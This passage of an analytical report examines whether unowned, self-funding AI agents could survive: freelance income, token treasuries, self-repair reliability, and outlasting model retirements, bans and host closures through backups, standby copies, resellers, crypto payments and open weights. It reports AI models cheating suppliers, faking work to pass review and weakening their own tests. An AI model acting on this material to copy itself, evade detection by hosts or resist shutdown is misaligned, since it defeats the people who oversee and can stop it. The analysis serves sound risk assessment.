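The simulated customers keep buying, however, and they can't complain to a platform or leave a bad review. That matters because some of the profit may come from cheating. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports deceptive behaviour by several Claude models and describes Fable 5 as worse in this respect than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. According to etailment, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson has also said that more ruthless models made more money in tests. Outside a simulation, suppliers may soon stop dealing with an agent that cheats them.

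Paid remote work is a more realistic test, since a self-funding agent could do it from a server. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index* contains 240 real projects from freelancers on the marketplace Upwork, including 3D models, videos and data analysis. The average project cost $632.60 and the median $200. Human reviewers compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. When the paper came out in 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Qu and colleagues cite this figure as evidence that agents struggle to earn money.

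That figure is far out of date. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Fable 5 in mid-2026. By October the best models managed about a fifth of the projects, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 on 9 November, about double the scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

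What these scores mean for break-even depends on the price of an attempt. If a client pays only for acceptable work, then:

expected profit per attempt = success rate × fee − cost of the attempt

The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. At a success rate of 15.8% and the average fee, an attempt brings in about $100, so an agent that spent the full $150 each time would lose money. At 41.3%, an attempt brings in about $261, so Fable 5.2 would make a comfortable profit on the average project if it also needs no more than $150. On a project with the median fee, it would bring in only about $83.

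This calculation could understate or overstate an agent's profit. The Center for AI Safety set the $150 limit high enough for most projects to finish below it, so typical costs were lower. An agent could also choose the jobs it is good at. But a few expensive projects raise the average fee, and the ones an agent completes may be mostly cheap. Upwork would also deduct its charges from the fee.

A larger difficulty is that an unsupervised agent has to judge when its work is good enough to send. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human reviewers passed 6.25%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom because its 3D model was malformed. An agent with similarly poor judgement would send clients work they would refuse to pay for, and its reputation would suffer.

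The index also leaves out projects that involve dealing directly with a client. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed three tests of this kind and concluded that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to imply full automation of a profession. Results from an actual workplace support this conclusion. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models some of the research organisation Epoch AI's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average in October. A follow-up the next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

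Still, a self-funding agent needs only a few hundred dollars a month, so it doesn't have to be as good as an employee. A model that can finish two projects in five to a client's satisfaction could probably earn that if somebody supplied the projects. Lack of ability may well have been enough to stop such an agent in 2025, but by late 2026 the shortage of customers looks like the bigger obstacle. The x402 census found that other agents buy very little. People do spend a lot on freelance work, but an agent must reach them through marketplaces that can close its account or ask it to identify itself.

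### Would cheaper models close the gap?

Models keep getting cheaper and better, so an agent that loses money today, as in the trials, may make a profit next year. Qu and colleagues mention MiniMax M2.5, a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations, or $24 a day. They also cite a report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or nearly $29 a day. An agent with that income and that running cost would have less than $5 a day left for everything else. But the two figures come from different systems, and the advertising income was for a single good week and may not last once a site's operators notice that the posts are machine-written.

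A lower price per token doesn't always mean a lower price per job. Fable 5.2 is cheaper per token than its predecessor. Yet *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that it cost an average of $26.54 per task on one set of benchmarks. The model generated almost four times as much text as the median model and took about 45 minutes per task. A month's income from the Manifund trial would have paid for about 4% of one task. An agent can use a cheaper model for routine work, but the success rates that make freelance work look profitable were achieved by expensive models.

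If costs fell tenfold every year while income stayed the same, the agent behind samiopenlife would break even in less than two years, and the Manifund agent in about two and a half. Inference costs could conceivably fall that fast, but this is harder to imagine for server rental, which was the main expense in the Manifund trial.

An agent's income probably wouldn't stay the same, because competition would push its fee down along with its costs. A client who can buy Fable 5.2's work directly has little reason to pay an agent much more than the model costs, and thousands of other agents can offer the same service. To keep a margin, an agent needs something its customers can't easily get elsewhere, such as a good reputation, unusual data or a willingness to take responsibility for mistakes. An agent that nobody owns would struggle to offer the last of these, because a dissatisfied client would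 have no one to sue.

The agents on build or die already cost very little to run, but they mostly resell public information that buyers can get for themselves. Better models might help them find something more valuable to sell, which seems a more promising way to break even than cutting costs further. Cheaper models would still reliably help agents last longer, because halving the costs of an agent with almost no income roughly doubles the time it can survive on a given reserve.

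### Money from token buyers

The largest sums that agents have received came from selling tokens. Yu and colleagues examined 11 agent projects, each with a token and a treasury (a pool of money for the agent to invest). By the end of February 2026, the treasuries had a combined net gain of $34.3 million, while the 925,323 people and programs that had held the tokens had a combined net loss of $191.7 million. At the peak, the holders had a net gain of more than $2 billion on paper. The top 1% of the wallets that made money took 81.4% of all the gains, and 62.2% of wallets lost money.

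Yu and colleagues found that a treasury's results had no reliable effect on the returns of the people who held its token. The treasuries didn't always grow at the holders' expense. On Zerebro, the treasury and the holders both gained, and on Truth Terminal the treasury lost while the holders gained overall. Token prices depended mostly on enthusiasm for AI agents. The token behind Eliza was worth $2.7 billion at its peak, but its treasury never held more than $23 million.

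This income is weak evidence of an agent's ability to earn, because the buyers weren't paying for work. Most hoped to resell the token at a higher price. Once the excitement passed, the tokens lost 93% of their peak value on average, so a second sale would have raised far less. There is also little evidence that the agents could support themselves by trading. Before the stronger models of 2026 came out, the team behind ElizaOS told Yu and colleagues that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight. Trading is a fair test of ability because a market will always take an order, so a lack of demand can't explain poor results.

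Token money counts as part of the reserve in the runway formula, not as revenue in the break-even condition. A reserve can still last a long time. Eliza's treasury had shrunk to about $139,000 by 30 November 2025, but at $10 a day that would cover 38 years of server bills. The real figure would be lower, because such treasuries consist largely of obscure tokens whose price would fall if the agent sold many of them.

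With enough capital, an agent might be able to pay its bills from interest without touching the reserve. At 4% interest, about $91,000 would yield $10 a day. An agent as frugal as those on build or die would need only about $1,600, though it would risk losing that capital if whoever pays the interest failed. This agent wouldn't count as self-funding, since somebody gave it the money, but a sponsor could provide the $1,600 at launch and do nothing more.

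## Can an agent repair itself for months on end?

An agent funded by the interest on a sponsor's $1,600 would still stop if its software broke and nobody fixed it. Qu and colleagues describe self-repair as a loop in which the agent observes its own performance (profit, failure rate, any bans), proposes a change, tests it, deploys it, monitors the result, and rolls the change back if it made things worse. The agent also has to work out what caused the fault before it can propose a change.

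Suppose an agent sells a service that converts documents from one format to another for a small fee. Its web certificate expires on Friday. On Monday, the maintainers of a library (a package of ready-made code) release a version that renames a setting, and the agent's server installs it automatically. The program that renews the certificate uses this library and no longer works. The repair would go like this:

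1. The agent has to notice the fault. The renewal fails on Tuesday, but customers can't tell, because the old certificate works until Friday. Only a check of the renewal log or the expiry date would reveal the problem.
2. It diagnoses the cause. The certificate issuer, the domain's records and the library could each be at fault, and the date of the update points to the library.
3. It proposes a change. It could reinstall the old version of the library, which is quick but misses later security fixes, or edit the renewal program to use the setting's new name.
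4. It tests the change on a copy of the server. The test should include a paid conversion as well as a renewal, because other parts of the service may use the same library.
5. It deploys the change, obtains the new certificate and restarts the web server, which might otherwise keep using the old certificate from its memory.
6. It watches the result for a few days by connecting from another machine, as a customer would.
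7. If conversions start failing, it rolls the change back. It must keep the new certificate while doing so, because after Friday a complete copy of last week's server would have an expired one.

A current model can probably carry out each of these steps, but it is harder to do all of them every time for years, including the ones that seem unnecessary at the time.

### Repairing one incident

Site reliability engineering is the job of keeping online services running. Researchers test agents at it by breaking a live system and asking the agent to fix it. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) has 90 such problems, ranging from a wrong network port to a failing disk, and adds unrelated glitches as distractions. Agents using models from early 2026 correctly diagnosed 38.1% to 72.6% of the problems and fixed 40.4% to 78.5%, depending on the agent and model.

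*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) set more recent models a stricter test, giving agents an hour to repair faults in an online shop, a business-management system and a workplace chat system. A repair passed only if the service stayed healthy under continuing traffic, the fix survived a restart or a repeat of whatever had triggered the fault, and the agent hadn't damaged anything else. Over 3,000 trials on 20 tasks, with no human help, the best setup passed 64.3% of the time. Averaged across each model's settings, the pass rate was 59% for GPT-6 Astra, 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 44% for Claude Fable 5.1. An attempt with GPT-6 Astra cost $3.28 on average, or about nineteen days' spending for one of the frugal agents on build or die.

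Agents often failed even after finding the right fix. They typically made their first correct change within about three minutes. In 1,638 trials the agent carried out every action in the reference solution, but only 59% of those trials passed. Some agents stopped while a backlog was still clearing or while damaged records remained. Others kept adjusting the system and undid their own repair. Agents that finished within two minutes of applying the full fix passed 72% of the time, compared with 19% for those that continued for ten minutes or more. In about 40% of all failures, a change that was in place when the agent finished didn't last through the restart or the next trigger.

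Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased the pass rate only from 39.2% to 43.8%, a difference that could be chance, and multiplied the cost by 2.3. Human specialists may still be far better at repair. Fu and colleagues cite a separate benchmark of database faults on which human administrators safely repaired 93.4%, while the best automated system managed 17.9%.

Faults can also overlap. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) injected about sixty faults into a live system in an hour, watched for another half hour, and woke the agent every two minutes throughout. Each fault lasted between four and twelve minutes. The best method, a fixed set of rules with no language model, repaired only 2.4% of the faults in time. Some agents left users worse off than if nobody had touched the system.

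This result is weaker evidence about a document converter than it may seem, because Tian and colleagues tested only cheaper models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and chose a fault rate far above that of a normal hour. When a run had five faults instead of sixty, one of the agents handled 16.7% of them from start to finish, up from none, although the shorter runs differed in other ways too. A small service might have one serious fault a month. The single-incident tests are therefore a better guide to its chances, although an agent's attempted repair can do more harm than the fault.

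### How long a job can agents finish?

In the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, but that leading systems struggled with "recovering from basic errors in longer workflows". Agents have improved a great deal since then.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tracks this progress by measuring models' time horizons. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert takes on tasks that the model has an even chance of completing. METR's tests in the spring were unreliable above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human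 Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

A week isn't directly comparable with February's half hour, because the February figure was for tasks that agents completed reliably, while METR's headline measure requires success only half the time. Progress beyond half an hour still reflects a real gain in ability. Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, but difficulty rises steadily with length beyond 30 minutes.

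Measurements from ordinary work give shorter times. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that benchmarks greatly overstate how long a job an AI can do, because real work is messier. METR's new tests also support this conclusion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when AI models designed evaluations, METR's staff judged none of them useful.

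For self-repair, however, the length of the longest task an agent can complete matters less than one might expect. METR notes that its time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can run by itself. It would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Keeping a web service running is mostly a series of short tasks like this. Renewing a certificate or adapting to a changed library might take an engineer an hour or two, which is well within the reach of current models. But the agent must succeed almost every time, and a time horizon based on a 50% success rate is a poor guide to that reliability. METR doesn't publish a 99% time horizon because an accurate one would need many more tasks, and very short ones.

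### Why weeks are harder than a long task

Qu and colleagues mention a 100,000-line compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) that Anthropic's agents wrote with little human guidance. Anyone can check a compiler by compiling known programs, and the job ends when those programs work. An agent that has to keep itself running never reaches a final test, because the next library update could break the document converter even if it works today.

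*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) is an unusually detailed record of what goes wrong over weeks. Wu's personal assistant, which is built on OpenClaw and has about 40 scheduled jobs, has run continuously since March 2026. In eight weeks it had 22 silent failures, meaning faults that occurred while every automatic check passed. They lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. The system had 4,286 automated tests, yet a person reading the assistant's output caught roughly 70% of the failures, often because a message looked odd or hadn't arrived. An agent without an owner would have no such reader, though a customer might complain.

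The assistant ran on Qwen3-class models, which are weaker than today's best, and Wu counted only failures that the tests had missed. A stronger model would presumably have prevented some of them. But many had little to do with intelligence and came from permissions, unfinished installation steps and improperly connected alarms. Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the existing checks could not have fully prevented any of them, mostly because nobody had thought of that type of fault. Checks added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13 of them.

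An agent's memory can also cause problems. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so a long-running agent has to summarise its history or store it elsewhere. *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026) describes how summaries lose the details that connect one decision to the next, and how a memory system can fail unnoticed while people still trust it. An agent may also have the current facts in front of it but act on an older version, which *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) calls "state drift". For example, the document converter's agent might reinstall the old library months later because an early note describes it as the fix.

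Behaviour can drift along with memory. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) found accumulated drift in 56 of 695 incidents. In one, customers talked Claude into giving away the stock of an office vending business it was running. The drift took three weeks, and no single exchange looked like a breakdown.

Agents can also stop working. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave cheaper models recurring duties over several simulated weeks, using recorded news, market prices and social-media posts. One agent, running on Claude Haiku, delivered its daily digest for a week, went idle for three weeks, then tried to send all the missing issues on the last day. Others picked a poor routine at the start and never revised it. On one task, a run that checked for new posts every twelve hours scored 5.5 out of 100, while runs that checked every six hours scored 38. The agents did some routine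 duties perfectly, but on every task the largest source of variation was between repeated runs of the same setup, so two identical agents could have very different lifespans.

Self-modification adds to the risk because every repair changes the program that will carry out the next one. Qu and colleagues warn that self-improvement can break what used to work, but they argue this without testing it. Wu records a clear case from ordinary maintenance, in which a helper program meant to fix one silent failure caused about twenty other scripts to quit halfway through. An agent that rewrites itself may also weaken the tests that would have exposed a bad change.

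The most dangerous errors destroy the means of repair. If the document converter's agent uses the faulty library to reach its language model, the update cuts it off from the model it needs to work out a fix. An agent could also delete its own login, fill the disk that holds its logs or block its own network access while tightening security. Something similar happened to Wu's assistant when it wrote "task complete" notes into a file that controlled the system's behaviour. Its owner received no replies for the next 13 hours, although every component was working as designed. The owner eventually fixed it from outside, but an unattended agent could not have counted on that help.

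The tests differ a good deal in length and in how much help the agents had:

| Source | Design | Length | Result | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | 90 problems in live systems | One problem per run | 40.4–78.5% fixed | None during the run |
| Fu and colleagues | 20 incidents, with checks that repairs last | Up to an hour | 64.3% for the best setup | None during the run |
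| Tian and colleagues | About 60 overlapping faults | 90 minutes | At most 2.4% repaired in time | None during the run |
| Jin and colleagues | Eight recurring duties, cheaper models | Simulated weeks | From perfect to almost no useful work | None during the run |
| Wu | One real assistant | Eight weeks | 22 silent failures | The owner noticed about 70% and repaired the system with Claude's help |

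The table has no long, unattended run with one of the best models of late 2026. The strongest models appear only in the hour-long test, and the agent's owner kept stepping in during the one real run of several weeks.

### How a small daily risk adds up

Let p be the chance that an agent makes an unrecoverable error on a given day, meaning one after which it never works again without outside help. If this chance stays the same and the days are independent, then:

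chance of surviving n days = (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.5%, an agent has a 99.5% chance of surviving any one day, but only about a 16% chance of surviving a year, since 0.995³⁶⁵ is about 0.16. Half of such agents would be gone in less than five months.

| Daily chance of an unrecoverable error | Surviving 30 days | Surviving a year | Surviving five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 2.6% | Practically none |
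| 0.5% | 86% | 16% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 97% | 69% | 16% |
| 0.01% | 99.7% | 96% | 83% |

These agents are hard to distinguish in a month-long trial. Even with a 0.5% daily risk of a fatal error, about six out of seven would finish the month and appear healthy. To last twenty years on average, an agent would need a daily risk of about 0.014%, or one fatal error in 7,300 days.

Nobody seems to have measured this risk for a real agent. Wu's assistant had a silent failure about every two and a half days. If one in eighty of those would have been fatal without its owner's help, the daily risk was about 0.5%. That figure is a guess, and it describes a complicated system with many jobs. A simple document converter should have fewer faults.

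The risk also differs between agents, so using the average underestimates how many survive. If half the agents have a daily risk of 0.1% and the other half 0.9%, the average is still 0.5%, but about 37% survive the year instead of 16%. Most of the survivors come from the safer half. Identical setups varied considerably in Jin and colleagues' tests, so it seems likely that a few agents would last a long time and many would fail early.

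### Can backups make errors survivable?

The calculation counts only irreversible errors, and good engineering can make those rare. An agent could save a copy of its code, memory and settings every night. A small separate program, called a watchdog, could restart the agent when it stops responding and restore last night's copy if the restart doesn't help. The watchdog doesn't need a language model, so it would still work if a bad update had cut the agent off from its model.

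Restarts also help with milder problems. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes coding agents that ran for tens of hours. After a few hours they became less active and often fell into idle loops. Hourly resets helped. The agents saved notes to files before each reset, and an automatic message prompted them to continue whenever they stopped. Software can do all of this without a person. Jin and colleagues also improved results on one task by running three agents at once and dropping the weaker ones after a few days, at about 1.6 times the cost.

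Recovering from failed repairs could matter more to an agent's survival than making better first attempts. Suppose an agent has one serious incident a month and repairs 64.3% of them, like the best setup in Incident-Arena. If every failed repair were fatal, its chance of surviving twelve incidents would be about 0.5%. If backups rescued it after 90% of failed repairs, that chance would rise to 65%, and if they rescued it after 99%, to 96%.

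These figures hold only if each rescue has the same chance of working, whatever went wrong. In practice, an agent that fails once may fail again in the same way. METR found that on tasks lasting roughly one and a half to three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Restarting the agent would help with the mixed third but not with the tasks it always fails. Restoring last night's copy wouldn't help either if the fault is outside the agent. The restored document converter would break again because it would still depend on the changed library.

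Backups can also fail without anyone noticing. The 60-day fault in Wu's system occurred because the operating system was blocking backups to an external drive. It also blocked some diagnostic tools, whose empty results looked normal. The system's watchdog was once down for seven days because nothing was monitoring it. To trust a backup, an agent would have to restore it regularly on a spare machine and check that the copy works.

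Even a working backup may leave out something important. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, notes that the part of a system that can be rolled back is usually separate from the part that holds the agent's memory. An agent could end up with last week's code and this week's memory, or the reverse. No backup can reverse a payment or win back a customer who has left. An agent that keeps its backups in the same hosting account as everything else will also lose them if the host closes the account.

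## What happens when its model or host is withdrawn?

An agent can survive the loss of its host if it keeps a backup elsewhere, and the backup can be very small. According to *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from early 2026, the text files that give an OpenClaw agent its distinct character and instructions take up about 50 kilobytes. Even with a history and a to-do list, the total would be about a megabyte. The rest is public software that any new server can download.

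In the essay's example, an owner, Alice, tells her agent to copy itself to DigitalOcean. The agent uses her login to rent a server, connects to it, downloads OpenClaw, copies its own files across and starts the program. An agent leaving its host could do the same and then shut down the old copy. If it had little money, it could try a free plan from Oracle Cloud, Render or Hugging Face. A small server is enough because the language model runs elsewhere.

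The agent can't rent a new server once its host has switched it off, so it has to prepare the move in advance. It needs a standby server with a recent copy of its files and access to its wallet. The standby should start working only when the first copy stops responding. If the standby mistakes a network fault for a shutdown, both copies will spend from the same wallet and answer the same customers.

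Copying a model's weights, which are its trained parameters, takes far longer than copying a personality in this way. *Personality Self-Replicators* puts a model with 500 billion parameters at about a terabyte, or 20 million times the size of the personality files. At an upload speed of 10 megabits a second, the personality files would take less than a second to copy and the weights more than nine days. An agent that copies only its personality can move almost anywhere, but it needs somebody else to run a model for it. If it also copies the weights, it can do without a model supplier, but it needs expensive hardware to run them. It would also have to steal the weights if the model is closed.

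Most agents would find a new host more easily than a new model. An agent can get its model directly from the developer, through a reseller that offers many models, or by running an open-weight model on rented hardware.

### Models with an end date

Developers regularly retire their older models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. The four Claude models that the company retired between June and November 2026 were 12 to 14 months old, going by the dates in their names. All requests to a retired model return an error. Make, a service for building automations, warned customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any automation using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date unless they chose a newer model.

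Notice periods vary widely:

| Supplier and type of model | Minimum notice | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, publicly released | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: 23 November 2026 to 22 January 2027 |
| OpenAI, generally available | 6 months | GPT-5: 11 June to 11 December 2026 |
| OpenAI, specialised and image models | 3 months | GPT Image 2: 10 November 2026 to 10 February 2027 |
| OpenAI, previews | Possibly only 2 weeks | GPT-5.5 Cyber preview: 5 November 2026 to 1 February 2027 |
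| DigitalOcean, models it hosts | 14 days | May follow the developer's dates for commercial models |

OpenAI allows itself to give less notice before retiring a model for safety or compliance reasons. On 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January, giving three months' notice instead of six. A developer complained on OpenAI's forum that this was "without required notice". DigitalOcean removes a model from its control panel a week before retirement, but programs can still use it until the last day. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they operate, so an agent that uses Claude through either company has to check that company's schedule.

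An agent can handle most of the switch to a new model routinely. OpenAI publishes shutdown dates in machine-readable form, so a small program could check them every day. The old and new models are both available during the notice period, so the agent can give them the same jobs, compare the results, and go back to the old model if the new one does badly.

Changing the model's name in the code isn't always enough to get an agent working again. On its newer models, Anthropic no longer lets customers adjust "temperature", which controls how varied the answers are. An agent that set its own temperature for Opus 4.5 and then switched to the recommended replacement, Opus 5.5, would get a new error until it removed the setting.

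If each model lasts 14 months, an agent will have to switch about 17 times in twenty years. If each switch has a 2% chance of failing permanently, the agent has a 71% chance of completing all 17. But an agent that keeps up with retirement announcements can try early in the notice period and have weeks to retry if the switch fails, so its risk from scheduled retirement should be much lower.

### Losing access overnight

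Notice periods don't protect an agent from a sudden ban. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order came at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and the company disabled both models for every customer that day because it concluded that it could not comply any other way. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported on 1 July that Anthropic had restored access to Fable 5 after the government relaxed the controls.

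An agent that could use only Fable 5 would have been unable to work for almost three weeks. Its bills would still have come due, and unless a separate program paid them, it could also have lost its server. This was attrition, because the government was worried about the model and had no particular agent in mind.

Anthropic's other models kept working, so a short list of alternatives would have solved the problem. A simple program can try the next model on the list whenever the first returns an error. Like the watchdog that restarts a stalled agent, this program needs no language model of its own.

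An account suspension is harder to get around because it can cut off every model from a supplier at once. Under its *Terms of Service* (2026), the reseller OpenRouter can block a customer if it reasonably believes the customer has broken a model developer's rules or may do so, or if the developer asks. OpenRouter will try to give notice but doesn't guarantee it. The customer then has to settle the matter with the developer, which keeps "sole control" over access to its model.

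An unowned agent may be unable to regain access. OpenRouter requires customers to be at least 18 and never to have had an account suspended there. It can also ask them for information to confirm that they are following a developer's rules, and restrict their access if they don't provide it.

Suppliers could also look for unsupervised agents. *Personality Self-Replicators* recommends that model companies learn to recognise requests from such agents, and that hosts watch for servers that contact model companies frequently. These checks would catch some agents, but others could split up their requests to look harmless or move to a company that doesn't check. Many ordinary businesses also run servers like this, so a host that relied on frequent contact alone would suspend many legitimate customers.

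### One account, many models

A reseller makes it much easier to change models. OpenRouter offers more than 400 models from over 80 providers, according to Stripe, the payments company that agreed in August 2026 to buy it. An agent with an OpenRouter account can often replace a retired model by changing one line in its settings.

However, the reseller is another supplier the agent depends on. Developers still control their closed models, so the reseller can't supply one that its developer has withdrawn everywhere. The agent also has to keep paying the reseller, and making payments has already caused trouble for software that uses cryptocurrency.

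In December 2024, OpenRouter's *Crypto Payments API* introduced a way for programs to buy credits from a crypto wallet without a person present. OpenRouter advertised it to anyone who wanted to build an agent that could "fund its own intelligence". OpenRouter has since removed the feature because Coinbase withdrew the service it relied on. Customers can still pay in cryptocurrency, but only on a web page.

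An agent that can use a browser might still manage to buy OpenRouter credits, but one that relied on the old method of buying them would eventually run out, even with plenty of money in its wallet. Buying years of credits in advance wouldn't be safe, since OpenRouter reserves the right to cancel unused credits after a year and never refunds cryptocurrency payments.

Some resellers are designed for agents with wallets. Circle, the issuer of the stablecoin USDC, lists a service called BlockRun that sells access to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models. The agent pays for each request from its wallet and needs no prepaid credits or API key. Code written for OpenAI's interface needs only a new web address and sign-in method to use BlockRun.

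BlockRun would be a useful backup if it works as advertised, but the seller's description doesn't show how reliable the service is. BlockRun presumably gets Claude and ChatGPT through its own accounts. If so, Anthropic or OpenAI could cut off all of BlockRun's customers by closing one account.

### The price of running your own model

An open-weight model removes the developer from the chain. Once the agent has a copy of the weights, the developer can't retire them. The difficulty is fitting the model into memory:

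memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

The essay's one-terabyte figure assumes two bytes for each of 500 billion parameters. Storing each parameter in one byte reduces this to 500 gigabytes, and using half a byte reduces it to 250, usually with some loss of quality. The model also needs memory for the text it is processing.

A data-centre processor such as Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Eight of them have 640, which is enough for the 500-gigabyte version with some room to spare. Suppose each processor rents for $2 an hour, a round number for illustration. With 730 hours in a month, the bill is:

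8 processors × $2 × 730 hours = $11,680 a month

An agent would have to complete 58 freelance projects a month, or nearly two a day, to pay that at the Remote Labor Index's median fee of $200. The 250-gigabyte version would fit on four processors and cost half as much.

Buying the model's output by the token is far cheaper for a small agent than renting eight processors. An agent that generates half a million tokens a day would pay about $600 a month at Fable 5.2's output price of $40 per million, plus a charge for the text it sends. Its output bill would match the rent only if it generated 292 million tokens a month, nearly twenty times as many.

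Qu and colleagues cite a price of one dollar an hour for MiniMax M2.5, which is far below this rent, probably because many customers share the same hardware. An agent that rents eight processors for itself pays for them even when it is idle.

The arrangements compare as follows, using the same half-million tokens a day:

| Source of the model | Who can cut the agent off | What switching involves | Monthly cost |
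|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer, or a government acting through it | A new model name, or a new account and code for another developer | About $600, plus input |
| A reseller | The reseller, the model's developer or a payment company | Usually a new model name | About $600, plus input and fees |
| Open weights on rented hardware | The hardware's host | Copying the weights and setup to another host | About $11,680 |

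A cheaper option is to buy the output of an open-weight model from a host that serves many customers. If DigitalOcean drops the model with two weeks' notice, another company may offer the same weights. The agent would rent its own hardware only if no other company did. Eight processors rent for $384 a day, so a reserve of $3,000 would pay for about a week while the agent looked for another supplier.

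The agent could also keep a much smaller model for emergencies. A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, needs 15 gigabytes, so it fits on a single processor costing $48 a day. Such a model might do poor work for customers but still be able to pay bills and find a new supplier.

Relying on open weights would make the agent somewhat less capable. *Personality Self-Replicators* noted in early 2026 that only the most advanced models could run as long-lived agents, and predicted that open models would follow. If open models trail closed ones by 3 to 12 months, as Bengio and colleagues estimated, those available in late 2026 should roughly match the best closed models of late 2025 to September 2026. That is probably enough for a simple service, though a weaker model would make more of the mistakes that can end an agent.

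### Buterin's objection

People began arguing publicly about the dependence on model companies in February 2026, when Sigil Wen announced Automaton, the self-funding agent program from Conway Research. Wen described it as the first AI to fund its own existence and replicate without a human. Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402* reports his view that AI is now held back by a lack of permission to act rather than a lack of intelligence.

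Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, replied that Automaton was not sovereign because it ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to CryptoRank's *‘This is wrong,’ Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI*, he accused Wen of acting as if "centralized trust assumptions can be put in a corner and ignored". EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* points out that giving an agent a wallet does not decentralise its model.

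Buterin also thought the goal was a mistake. He argued that AI systems are more likely to go wrong the longer they act without human feedback, and that very powerful ones could cause irreversible harm. This objection to building such agents would apply equally to one that did not depend on OpenAI or Anthropic.

Buterin is right that Automaton isn't sovereign, if sovereign means that no outside party can stop it. But an agent can last a long time without being sovereign if it can replace lost suppliers before it loses them all. Suppose it uses three model suppliers, and each has a 20% chance of dropping it in a given year. If these events are independent, the chance of losing all three in one year is 0.8%.

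Withdrawals by the three suppliers may well not be independent. A government could order every model company in its country to block unsupervised agents, or the agent could send spam that breaks every supplier's rules. If such an event has a 5% chance of removing all three at once each year, the total annual risk of losing them all rises to almost 6%. The agent could reduce this risk by choosing suppliers in different countries, but that wouldn't help if its own behaviour was the problem.

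Automaton's reliance on Conway Cloud is a more immediate weakness than its reliance on large companies, because Conway Cloud could fail while OpenAI and Anthropic were still selling to everyone else.

Some crypto developers think the answer is decentralised computing markets, where many independent owners rent out their hardware, usually for cryptocurrency, so no single company controls the supply. But Allen and colleagues write that the industry has mostly focused on showing that decentralised training of large models is possible, and still needs rigorous cost comparisons with centralised services. They also warn that many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only".

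The reliability of blockchains is not good evidence that these markets would be reliable. Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, as Allen and colleagues note, although some other blockchains have failed repeatedly. Bitcoin stays up because many computers check the same fairly simple transactions. Having thousands of computers repeat the work of a large language model would cost far too much. A decentralised market would more likely run each request on one machine or a few, and the agent would depend on whoever owned them.

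The Moltbunker project claims to let agents copy themselves across a network without gatekeepers. *Personality Self-Replicators* calls it probably a crypto scam but considers it plausible that something similar will work within a year. For now, the better answer to Buterin is an open-weight model that several ordinary hosts offer. Each host is a centralised company, but none can stop the others from running the same weights.

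### Is it still the same agent?

An agent that changes its model replaces the part that makes its decisions. Whether it is still the same agent depends partly on why people ask. If they want to know whether it has escaped attrition, the main question is whether the same operation is still running. By that test, it is the same agent if it keeps its wallet, accounts, memory and customers, much as a shop can stay in business after all its staff have changed.

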